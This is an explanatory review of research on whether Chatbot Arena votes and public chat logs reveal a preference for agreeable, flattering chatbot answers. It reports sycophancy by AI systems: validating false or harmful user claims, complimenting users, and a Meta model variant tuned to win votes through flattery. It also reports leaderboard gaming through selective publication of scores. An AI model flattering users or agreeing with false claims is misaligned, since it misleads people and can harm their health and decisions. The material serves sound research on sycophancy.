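# Arena votes and logged chats as evidence about the feedback AI labs get from their own users

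## Production feedback and its public substitutes

Production feedback is the record an AI lab keeps of how users react to its own chatbot's answers. Users can press a thumbs-up button, pick one of two drafts, ask for another attempt or never come back, and the lab can count all of these. Labs use this feedback to choose which version of a model to release, and some train their models on it.

Little production feedback leaves the company that collects it. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to competition and the proprietary nature of the data. Even papers by a lab's own staff leave out data. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on the heart emojis its users left, but redacts the numbers on the chart comparing predicted and actual rates of heart reactions. Without this data, outsiders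 mostly can't check whether a lab's users reward flattery, as the lab itself can.

Outside researchers study public data instead: votes and conversations from a website where visitors compare chatbots, and chat logs that people agreed to share. To draw conclusions about users of ChatGPT or Claude, they have to assume that those users respond the way the people in the public data do.

### When agreement is sycophancy

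Sycophancy is agreeing with, validating or praising a user when the case calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Suppose a woman writes that she takes her blood-pressure tablets even when she feels fine, because high blood pressure usually has no symptoms, and asks if that makes sense. A chatbot that agrees with her is right. If she writes instead that she has stopped taking them because she feels fine, a chatbot that congratulates her on listening to her body is being sycophantic, even though its tone may be the same in both answers.

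Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into their measurements in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta. They label each claim a user makes as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of religion or values, or unverifiable because it concerns private experience. They also record user openness, which is how receptive the message is to disagreement. For example, "Am I making a mistake?" is open, while "I've decided, so spare me the lecture" is not. They then grade each answer on a seven-step scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation).

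The agreeability margin, calculated from those grades, is how often the preferred answer is the more agreeable one minus how often it is the less agreeable one. If the winner was more agreeable in 30 votes out of 100, less agreeable in 20 and equally agreeable in 50, the margin is +10 points. The margin includes both warranted and unwarranted agreement, so a positive margin may only mean that people like hearing they are right when they are right. A researcher studying sycophancy therefore has to split the votes by whether the user's claim is valid.

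There is a further complication when the two answers come from different models. If the stronger model also happens to be the more agreeable one, agreeable answers will win more often even among voters who care about nothing but accuracy. The pooled effect of a trait is its link with winning across all votes. The within-model effect is the link that remains after allowing for how strong each model is. (Style control, an adjustment for length and formatting on the best-known voting site, deals with a related problem.)

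### From a click to a trained chatbot

Preference data are records of which of two or more answers a person preferred. A lab uses them to train a reward model, which some labs call a preference model: a second model that reads a conversation and an answer and gives the answer a score. In the usual version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the predicted probability that answer A beats answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

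P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the recorded choices as well as possible. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) use this formula for comparisons by trained annotators in *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of how Meta develops the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A thumbs-up on a single answer involves no comparison, so for such reactions they fit a classifier that estimates the chance that a given answer will draw the reaction. Han and colleagues do the same with heart reactions.

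Next, in reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT, with several reward signals used at once to assess whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

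A chatbot can learn to flatter without anyone asking for flattery. If agreement helps predict which answer people chose, a reward model fitted to their choices will tend to score answers that agree with the user higher, and the chatbot will tend to learn to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that this could happen even where people had good reasons for their choices, because ratings that favour agreement with valid claims may still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

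The effect of a user signal also depends on the other signals used in training. Han and colleagues compared models trained with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on predicted hearts, keeping the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and the weight on safety at 0.3. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy in April 2025 included, among other changes, a new reward signal based on thumbs ratings.

Production feedback can shape a model in other ways too. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on their annotators' comparisons as a reward, and used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the chat to help select sampled answers for a training set. A lab that didn't train on any user signal could still run A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of the model and compare how those users behave. If the more flattering version tends to do better and the lab keeps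 releasing the winner, the product gets more flattering over time.

### What labs record

Users give explicit ratings by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, attaching an emoji, typing a comment about the answer, or choosing between two answers shown side by side. The side-by-side choice has the same form as a vote on a public comparison site. Hardly any users give ratings. In Han and colleagues' data, about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, so few that the researchers had to oversample them to make up 10% of a training set of one million examples. The ratings are also self-selected, since users decide whether and when to react.

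Usage measures cover every user because nobody has to submit feedback. Nie and colleagues record whether a person sends another message within ten minutes of an answer. Han and colleagues mention whether the person comes back the next day. OpenAI lists usage patterns, along with thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, among the measures it compares in A/B tests. Usage measures are ambiguous, however, since a person may write again because the answer was good or because it was wrong.

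Implicit feedback is approval or dissatisfaction inferred from what a user writes or does after getting an answer, such as thanking the model, complaining, rephrasing the question, or asking it to regenerate the answer. It is the only kind of feedback on this list that an outsider can look for in a published chat log that has no ratings.

### Three public sources

An arena vote is a user's choice between two answers from unnamed models to a prompt the user wrote. The main source is Chatbot Arena, a free website that grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users between April 2023 and January 2024. In September 2024 Chatbot Arena moved to a separate website, where it became LMArena (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024, by LMSYS, the research group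 that first ran it). Its news page dates the present name, Arena, to January 2026, when it had more than five million users a month by its own count.

These votes have also become training data. In October 2026 Arena described an image model that it had trained on five million of them, so for that model the votes were the feedback itself rather than a substitute for it.

A tally of wins and losses is of little use for studying flattery, because researchers have to read the answers to see whether the winning one flattered the user. Released arena conversations include those answers. LMSYS (2023) published 33,000 conversations from the site's first months with the users' votes, and LMArena (2025) published another 140,000, each marked as a win for one side, a tie or "both bad". Zheng and colleagues assembled a much larger set, without votes, from the same website and an earlier demonstration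 page. Nearly half of its million conversations are with one model, Vicuna-13B, a version of the site's default chatbot.

Chat logs come from people who were simply using a chatbot. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to the models behind ChatGPT through two public web pages. Users needed no account but had to agree to the collection and release of their transcripts. The first full release held just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses, and a later one holds 4.74 million, according to the dataset card for *WildChat-4.8M-Full*.

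| Release | Collected | Conversations | Rating attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| First arena release (LMSYS) | April–June 2023 | 33,000 | User's vote |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (Zheng and colleagues) | April–August 2023 | 1 million | None |
| WildChat (Zhao and colleagues) | April 2023–May 2024 | 1.04 million | None |
| Arena release of 2025 (LMArena) | April–July 2025 | 140,000 | User's vote |
| WildChat-4.8M, full version (*WildChat-4.8M-Full*) | 2023–July 2025 | 4.74 million | None |

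*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) shows how public chat logs can stand in for private records. Hicke and Tomlinson analysed conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which they could not release, and then repeated the work on WildChat so that others could inspect the method. Public chat datasets also lag behind live traffic, by an estimated 6 to 12 months according to the maintainers of *sharetrawl*, a collection of 244,000 chats that users had posted through public share links. The conversations in the table all date from July 2025 or earlier, so they cannot show how people respond to the models of 2026.

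### The earlier evidence from paid raters

Before researchers turned to Arena votes and logged chats, much of what they knew about people's preference for answers that agree with them came from crowdworkers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected from paid workers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, less assertive or a better match for the user's views. Then they fitted a regression that predicted the worker's choice from those features.

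It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not seen, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The effects were modest, with a single feature shifting the probability of winning by at most about six percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that probability.

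Optimising for these preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Anthropic's Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to give biased feedback on work they said they liked or disliked. But when Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 sampled answers, the answers repeated fewer mistakes and were less biased towards the user's guess on factual questions. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning. A preference in the data is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to how sycophantic the finished chatbot will be.

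Sharma and colleagues also showed crowdworkers a user's misconception with two replies, one that convincingly agreed with it and one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. By design, they were judging someone else's mistaken belief. The study is therefore suited to testing whether independent judges can tell a good argument from a bad one, but it is a weak test of whether people reward agreement with themselves.

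HH-RLHF has a milder form of the same problem. Zheng and colleagues count just 143 people who made its comparisons, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe them as simulating users, choosing the more helpful answer as if the request were their own. Someone paid to play a user has less at stake when an answer contradicts them than a real user does. Han and colleagues object more broadly that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, while people who use a chatbot have their own goals and values. Arena voters and WildChat users brought their own questions and got no instructions on what to value, so data from real users looked like the better guide.

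### Direction, size and situation

Real users of a public website are still not ChatGPT users, so data from them can match ChatGPT users' preferences in some respects and not in others. Three separate respects are the direction of a preference (whether people lean towards the more agreeable answer or away from it), its size (how strongly they lean), and the situations in which it appears (the kinds of claim, user and conversation).

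The direction of a preference is probably the easiest part to carry over, because it requires only that both groups lean the same way. Its size is much harder, partly because the units differ. An arena voter chooses between two answers, whereas a user gives a heart to one message in a thousand without seeing an alternative. Nobody can convert a ten-point margin in votes into a change in hearts or return visits without measuring both on the same answers. A lab needs to know the size to set the weights on its reward signals, because a strong signal for accuracy may outweigh a weak preference for agreement but not a strong one.

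Whether the preference does any harm depends largely on the situations it comes from. A margin of +10 is not a concern if it comes from valid claims, but it is likely to produce sycophancy if it is concentrated on invalid claims from users who have made it clear they don't want an argument.

The mix of conversations also affects the size of the overall preference for agreement. Suppose that people everywhere favour answers that agree with them by 20 points when they ask about their quarrels with other people, and are indifferent to agreement when they ask about code. A website where a tenth of the conversations are about quarrels and the rest are about code will show an overall margin of +2 points. A product where two-fifths are about quarrels will show +8, even though individual users' preferences are the same.

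## How arena votes are collected and what they reward in style

### From one vote to a score

When a visitor to Chatbot Arena asks a question, the site shows answers from two models side by side, labeled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for Model A, Model B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so visitors can't judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. The site chooses which two models answer, and it changes how often each model appears as it adds new models and retires old ones.

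The site scores models with the Bradley-Terry formula instead of a plain win rate, because a model could win most of its votes by meeting weak opponents. Labs use the same formula for reward models, but the site estimates a single strength, s, for each model instead of a score for each answer.

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) describes the estimation as a logistic regression. Each vote becomes a row of data, with +1 in the column for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right, and zeros elsewhere. The regression finds the model strengths that make the recorded wins and losses most probable, and the site rescales those strengths into points. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its votes against the other, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a smaller arena with a similar scoring method. If the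 wine-stain vote goes to a model that was 100 points behind, the estimated gap between the two models shrinks slightly.

### Adding style to the formula

A model's strength reflects everything that wins it votes, including long answers and neat formatting. In 2024 the votes put GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, surprisingly high and Anthropic's Claude models surprisingly low. Li and colleagues tested whether style was part of the reason by adding extra terms to the formula:

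P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + g_1·z_1 + g_2·z_2 + …))

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each g is a weight that the regression estimates together with the strengths. For length, z is the difference in tokens (words or pieces of words) divided by the answers' combined length. Twenty extra tokens therefore give a z of 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 500 and 520. The other features are the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

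Length mattered most, and formatting mattered much less. When the formula accounted for both, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. This adjustment, called style control, became the leaderboard's default view in May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*.

A researcher who wants to know what voters like can use the same regression and look at the weights instead of the strengths, but the regression still has to include the strengths. Suppose that a strong model beats a weak one in 70% of votes, and that voters don't care about bullet points. The strong model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the weak one in 20%. In 68 votes out of 100, exactly one answer will have bullet points, and in 64 of those it will be the strong model's. The bulleted answer wins about 46 of the 68, or 68%,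 which looks like a clear preference for bullet points. Once the regression includes the models' strengths, the preference disappears, because the strong model wins 70% of the time with or without bullet points.

The method only works if each model's style varies from answer to answer. If some models opened every reply with a compliment and the others never did, a regression could not separate voters' liking for compliments from the quality of the models that give them.

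### What length and a cheerful tone are worth

In April 2025, arena researchers Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended style control to tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read each conversation and label the tone of the chatbot's replies on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. They also counted emojis, then ran the regression twice, first with every feature and then with only emojis and tone.

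| Feature | Weight with all features | Weight with emojis and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | – |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Number of emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |

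Chen and colleagues don't state a unit for these weights. Researchers usually measure each feature in standard deviations so that the weights are comparable. If Chen and colleagues did the same, each weight is the change in the log-odds of winning for a one-standard-deviation difference in that feature. Between otherwise even models, an answer that is one standard deviation longer would then win about 56% of votes (1 / (1 + e^−0.2381) = 0.559), and an answer one standard deviation higher in very positive tone would win 50.7%. These advantages would be worth about 41 leaderboard points for length and 5 for tone.

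These figures look tiny beside the raw results, in which very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes. Part of the gap comes from the units, because one standard deviation is less than the full difference between an answer that has a tone and one that lacks it. If only one of the two answers had the tone in one vote out of ten, the full difference would be about three standard deviations, and the answer with the tone would have about a 52% chance of winning. Most of the rest of the gap should come from other differences that the regression adjusts for, since the very positive answers were also longer, more heavily formatted, or from stronger models. The second column of weights is consistent with this, because the weight on very positive tone is about a third smaller once length and formatting are in the regression.

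Emojis had a weight of almost exactly zero, despite their reputation for winning votes. They may have seemed effective because they tend to appear in long, cheerful answers. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that in most of these cases the user had asked for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me".

Tone is also a poor measure of sycophancy. Gemini was instructed to ignore the user's messages, so its labels don't show whether the chatbot agreed with the user. A warm reply encouraging the woman who had stopped her blood-pressure tablets to start taking them again would count as very positive, while a flat "yes, that's fine" would count as neutral even though it agrees with her.

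### Traits of the winning answers

Two other research groups used AI models to compare the answers, which let them look for traits closer to flattery. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 English conversations from a release of 100,000 that the arena collected between June and August 2024. For each pair of answers and each of 40 traits, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which answer showed more of the trait, or whether the trait didn't apply. They then compared the model's choices with the voters'.

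Their main measure, strength, is the share of votes in which the winner had more of a trait minus the share in which the loser did. It therefore depends on both how often the two answers differ in the trait and how often the answer with more of it wins. The agreeability margin uses the same subtraction, so their results can go on the same scale. The third column of the table converts their published agreement scores into win rates, to within about a point.

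| The answer… | Pairs where the trait separated the answers | Win rate of the answer with more of it | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 71% | 62% | +17 |
| is more verbose | 96% | 58% | +16 |
| makes more confident statements | 43% | 62% | +10 |
| agrees more with the user | 11% | 66% | +4 |
| agrees with the user even if factually incorrect | 5% | 65% | +2 |
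| compliments the user's question | 17% | 57% | +2 |
| admits limitations or uncertainty more | 27% | 41% | −5 |
| refuses to answer | 7% | 13% | −5 |
| is more concise | 47% | 40% | −9 |

Formatting and length influence arena votes the most because most pairs of answers differ in them. Answers differ far less often in how much they agree with the user, but when they do, the one that agrees more wins about two votes in three, a higher win rate than for formatting or length. This holds even when the answer agrees with something false, although only about one pair in twenty includes such agreement.

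These results are tentative for several reasons. Findeis and colleagues don't adjust for model strength or answer length, so their pooled effects could be distorted in the same way as the bullet points in the example above. Some of the "more agreeable" answers may also have won because the other model refused to help. Nobody has checked the labels for agreement or compliments. Two of the researchers labelled 101 comparisons by hand, but for ten other traits. Where their labels and Gemini's both marked a trait as applicable, they picked the same answer 95% of the time for verbosity but only 64% of the time for factual correctness. A label for "agrees even if factually incorrect" depends on getting the facts right, so it may well be among the noisier ones.

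The comparison with other data is more suggestive. Findeis and colleagues ran the same analysis on MultiPref, a dataset in which annotators judged answers to prompts from earlier collections. The answer that agreed with a false claim won only about 32% of the time there, against 65% in the arena. In PRISM, a set of conversations about contentious topics and values, it won 46% of the time. These differences are consistent with people being more forgiving of agreement when the claim is their own, but they don't prove it, because the prompts and models also differ between the three sets.

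In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) identified traits from the data instead of choosing them in advance. They turned every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and took the difference between the two answers in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks each difference down into a few recurring components, about 4 out of a possible 32. A language model read examples of each component and described it in words. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each component changed the chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant. They tried to exclude prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions.

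The largest effect Movva and colleagues found in the arena data was voters' dislike of refusals. Refusing the user's request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. Many of these refusals were correct. In the clearest examples, one model correctly turned down a toxic request while the other often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the second. Answers that avoided sexual descriptions also lost votes, even after the researchers controlled for refusals. In contrast, the people who rated the HH-RLHF answers for Anthropic tended to prefer answers that turned down violent or illegal requests.

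This preference carries over into training. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on arena votes and tested it on questions about safety. The model picked the right answer 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Reversing the votes in the 1,000 examples with the strongest refusal component raised the score to 46.2%, with no loss on other skills. So a fairly small number of votes of one kind can have a large effect on how a reward model scores on safety.

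Refusing is one way of resisting the user, so this result has some bearing on sycophancy. But a user who is refused an explicit story has a different complaint from one who is told their business plan is bad. Movva and colleagues also adjusted for length but not for model strength. If the models that refused most were weaker in other ways, some of the 31 points is due to those weaknesses.

### Votes inside a chat application

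Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena that partly addresses a possible objection to this evidence, that people who visit a website to compare chatbots are already inclined to compare them. Registered users of a chat application talk to a model of their choice, and the application occasionally offers them a comparison. They can skip it, but only before they see any answers. If they accept, their current model and a challenger both reply to the latest message with their names hidden. The user can prefer either answer or call both good or both bad, and the conversation then continues from the winning answer. This is closer than a comparison website to a side-by-side test inside a commercial chatbot, because it interrupts a conversation the user was already having.

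Scale's users had much the same tastes in style as Chatbot Arena's. An answer that was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. A gap of 2,000 tokens is around 1,500 English words, so one model had probably attempted far more of the task than the other. Scale also fitted the Bradley-Terry formula with terms for length, formatting and loading time, and found that users favoured longer and more heavily formatted answers. When it adjusted for length alone, two models that tend to give long answers dropped in the ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

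OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text through the interface that Scale used, and Scale showed users exactly what it received. Adjusting for formatting moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. Users of OpenAI's own product might never have seen those plain-text answers, so a model's arena record partly reflects how the arena displays its answers.

### Why a winning trait may not be a wanted one

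Scale's users also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale suggests that users may take a slow answer for a more thoughtful one, but acknowledges that a variable missing from the regression could explain the result. *compar:IA* (2026), an account of the French government's chatbot arena, expects the opposite, that users will take fast answers as a sign of fluency and reliability.

The same doubt applies to traits that people might like. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question where one model writes out its working, which makes the answer both longer and more likely to be right. A voter who cares only about correctness will tend to pick long answers. Including the models' strengths in the regression doesn't solve this, because the same model may show its working on one question and not on the next. Style control might even take credit away from a model for thoroughness.

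Traits also tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which ones win votes. In Findeis and colleagues' data, the answers that Gemini labelled more factually correct also tended to be longer, more structured and more confident. This may be a real pattern in the answers or a bias in Gemini's labelling. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) includes formatting, length and features of the language in a single ranking model of about 137,000 votes from the French arena, and finds that many of these traits' links with winning overlap. Flattery is probably even harder to isolate, since an answer that flatters the user may also be warm, long and willing to help.

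Researchers could settle the matter with an experiment that shows randomly chosen users the same answer with or without a compliment. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomised trials of this kind for length and formatting. Without such trials, the regressions show only which traits are associated with winning, after controlling for the factors the researchers measured.

Correlation may still be enough to predict how a chatbot will turn out. As Movva and colleagues note, a model can learn a trait from people's choices even if the trait didn't cause those choices. So the arena results are useful even though they don't establish what voters wanted.

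The *compar:IA* account warns that some voters may not read both answers, and may go by length, tone or formatting instead. Surge AI makes a much harsher version of this claim about LMArena. It reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of the votes it disputed, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Surge sells human annotation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid votes are worthless. The 52% also includes votes on which careful people could disagree, as well as plain errors like the cake pan one.

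Some evidence suggests that the way people judge answers affects how much style counts. In MultiPref, expert annotators favoured verbose answers by about 31 points, and non-experts by about 37. *SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-playing by chatbots, gave its annotators detailed criteria and required a written reason for every choice. The longer answer won only 51% of comparisons. The answers were also short, so the criteria can't fully explain this result. Still, arena voters' preference for longer answers seems to come at least partly from voting quickly and without set criteria. Giving a thumbs-up in a commercial chatbot is at least as quick and also involves no criteria.

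### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta entered a model that it had tuned for this kind of voting. On April 5, 2025, it released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and advertised an arena score of 1417, above GPT-4o and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports. The score belonged to a different version, listed in the arena as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which ranked second and which Meta described as optimised for conversation. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many users assumed that this version was the public model, then noticed that the public model lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style.

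In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena replied that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised to add the public version to the leaderboard and to change its own policies. It also released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, including the prompts, both answers and the votes (The Decoder, 2025). A Meta spokesperson, quoted in The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, said that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat and also did well on LMArena. The public version ranked 32nd when it joined the leaderboard, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

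Findeis and colleagues gave the public model the prompts from the released battles and had Gemini compare its answers with the experimental model's. The experimental version was more verbose, more enthusiastic and more heavily formatted in almost every pair. It also complimented the user's question more in at least 92% of pairs, and was friendlier in about as many. The differences between most other models in the study were far smaller. For example, GPT-5-Chat led GPT-4o by 20 points on compliments.

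A company tuned a model for human approval, and the resulting model gave compliments almost constantly and rose to second place. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across unrelated models, because the experimental and public versions were closely related and presumably had similar knowledge. It still doesn't show that the compliments won the votes, because the two versions also differed in length, formatting, warmth and emojis, and perhaps in ability. The experimental version fell noticeably in Chen and colleagues' adjusted ranking, which suggests that length, formatting and tone together accounted for part of its success. How much of that part was due to flattery is unknown.

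### Which answers voters get to see

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions Meta tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private Meta models in the arena in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. It found none from academic labs. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, and they say their experience submitting models prompted the study.

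At the time, a company could test several private versions of a model and publish only the score of the highest-scoring one. This inflates the published score even if the versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck and the highest of several tends to be a lucky one. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Nine models ranked between those two, although a 38-point gap means the higher-scoring version would win only about 55% of votes against the other.

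More importantly for the study of flattery, arena votes can affect the answers themselves. If votes favour a certain style, a company that picks the version with the most votes will tend to pick one with more of that style. Its next models may go further, because the arena also supplies the company with data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received less than a third between them. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34% of battles, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, ever exceeded 3.3%.

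Training on arena data helps a model win arena-style comparisons. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from arena prompts. Its win rate rose from 23.5% with no arena data to 49.9% when arena data made up 70% of the mixture. The benefit on other tasks was limited, which suggests that the model learned what does well in the arena more than it improved in general.

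As models adapt to the votes, the votes become less informative about what voters like. Movva and colleagues point out that preference data can show a preference for a feature only when the two answers differ in it. If both answers compliment the user's question equally, the vote is no evidence about compliments. In the mid-2024 data, the two answers differed in compliments in about one pair out of six. More recent models may differ less. Findeis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had a margin of +55 points over GPT-4o for compliments, but GPT-5.3-Chat, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had margins within 3 points of zero. Votes between those three would be very weak evidence of whether people still like compliments.

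## Whether arena voters prefer agreement and flattery

Most of the arena results so far concern style. Findeis and colleagues looked at agreement, but nobody had checked their agreement labels, and only one of those labels accounted for whether the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied agreement itself by having an AI model grade pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and two other preference datasets.

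### How the grader works

The grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labels each of the user's claims for validity, openness and stakes (how much harm the chatbot could do by handling the claim wrongly). The scale for answers runs from strong challenge (0) through soft challenge (1), clarifying questions (2), neutrality (3), omission of a concern the answer should have raised (4) and implicit validation (5) to explicit validation (6).

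Implicit validation is the least obvious of these. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the chatbot replies that there have been various theories and that the science is still debated. The reply treats a settled question as open and doesn't correct the user's mistake, though it never states that vaccines cause autism. Explaining that scientists reject the link and that the original study was fraudulent would be a strong challenge.

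The grader also flags an answer for inappropriate agreement if the answer fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, and for inappropriate pushback if the answer strongly challenges a valid claim. When a message contains several claims, as most arena messages in the study do, the answer's overall label comes from the claim it handled worst.

To test the first flag, three of the researchers labelled 299 answers. The grader matched their majority verdict on 92% of them. In all 24 disagreements, the grader had flagged an answer that the majority had not, so it flags sycophancy slightly too often. On another 99 examples, it matched the labels agreed by a group of experts 93% of the time. In both tests, the people labelling discussed their disagreements before settling on final labels, so their agreement doesn't show how often they would have agreed independently.

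A bigger limitation is that these tests checked the yes-or-no flag, whereas the agreeability margin depends on which of two answers scores higher on the scale. AI graders often disagree about that. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade many of the same pairs as the original grader. Any two of the three graders agreed on which answer was more agreeable, or that the two tied, in only 54% to 61% of pairs. The arena margin still changed little, from +8.6 points with the original grader to +10.2 with Claude and +9.2 with Gemini.

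If a grader's mistakes are unrelated to how people voted, they favour the winning answer about as often as the losing one, and mainly shrink the margin between the two. The average is therefore more reliable than any single grade. However, the comparison can't rule out a bias that all three graders share, such as mistaking a warm tone for agreement.

### How often the more agreeable answer wins

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 conversations from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. Besides Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, they used Community Alignment, a dataset designed for studying differences in values. Its annotators, who came from five countries, chose the best of four answers. The researchers split each choice into three pairs, matching the chosen answer with each of the others.

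| Dataset | Margin (points) | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Tie | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

Ties in agreeableness were the most common outcome in every dataset. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both the arena and HH-RLHF. Anthropic's paid workers therefore favoured agreement no more strongly than arena voters did. Their overall margin is larger only because the two answers they saw differed in agreeableness more often.

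Findeis and colleagues found a smaller arena margin for agreement, +4, but they counted every conversation, including requests for poems and code that contained nothing to agree with. At least a quarter of the arena conversations that Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled contained a claim. If the rest count as ties, the Bhattacharjee margin across all conversations is at least +2, so the two studies are roughly consistent.

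Community Alignment is the exception, as the more agreeable answer won only about 52% of the time even when the two answers differed. Language doesn't explain this, because the margin in the English part of the dataset was even lower, at +0.7. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task changes how people judge. An arena voter may pick the answer they like, while an annotator in a study of values may treat the choice more as a question of values.

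That is plausible, but the conversations differ too. In Community Alignment, 37% of conversations included a claim about what the user is like as a person, compared with 10% in the arena. The low average also combines strong preferences in opposite directions. Among American annotators, the margin was +10.1 for conversations with invalid factual claims and −14.2 for those with contested claims about the user's own character or abilities, although the second figure comes from only 89 conversations.

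### Which claims voters want agreement with

The next table breaks the margins down by the kind of claim, and then by how open the user was to disagreement.

| Claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +11.5 | +15.1 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
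| Contested, about the nature of AI | +12.1 | +11.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| Valid, user closed to disagreement | +21.8 | +19.3 | +8.6 |
| Valid, user open | +13.4 | +13.9 | +3.2 |
| Unverifiable, user closed | +17.2 | +5.6 | −1.4 |
| Unverifiable, user open | +5.3 | +8.4 | −0.9 |
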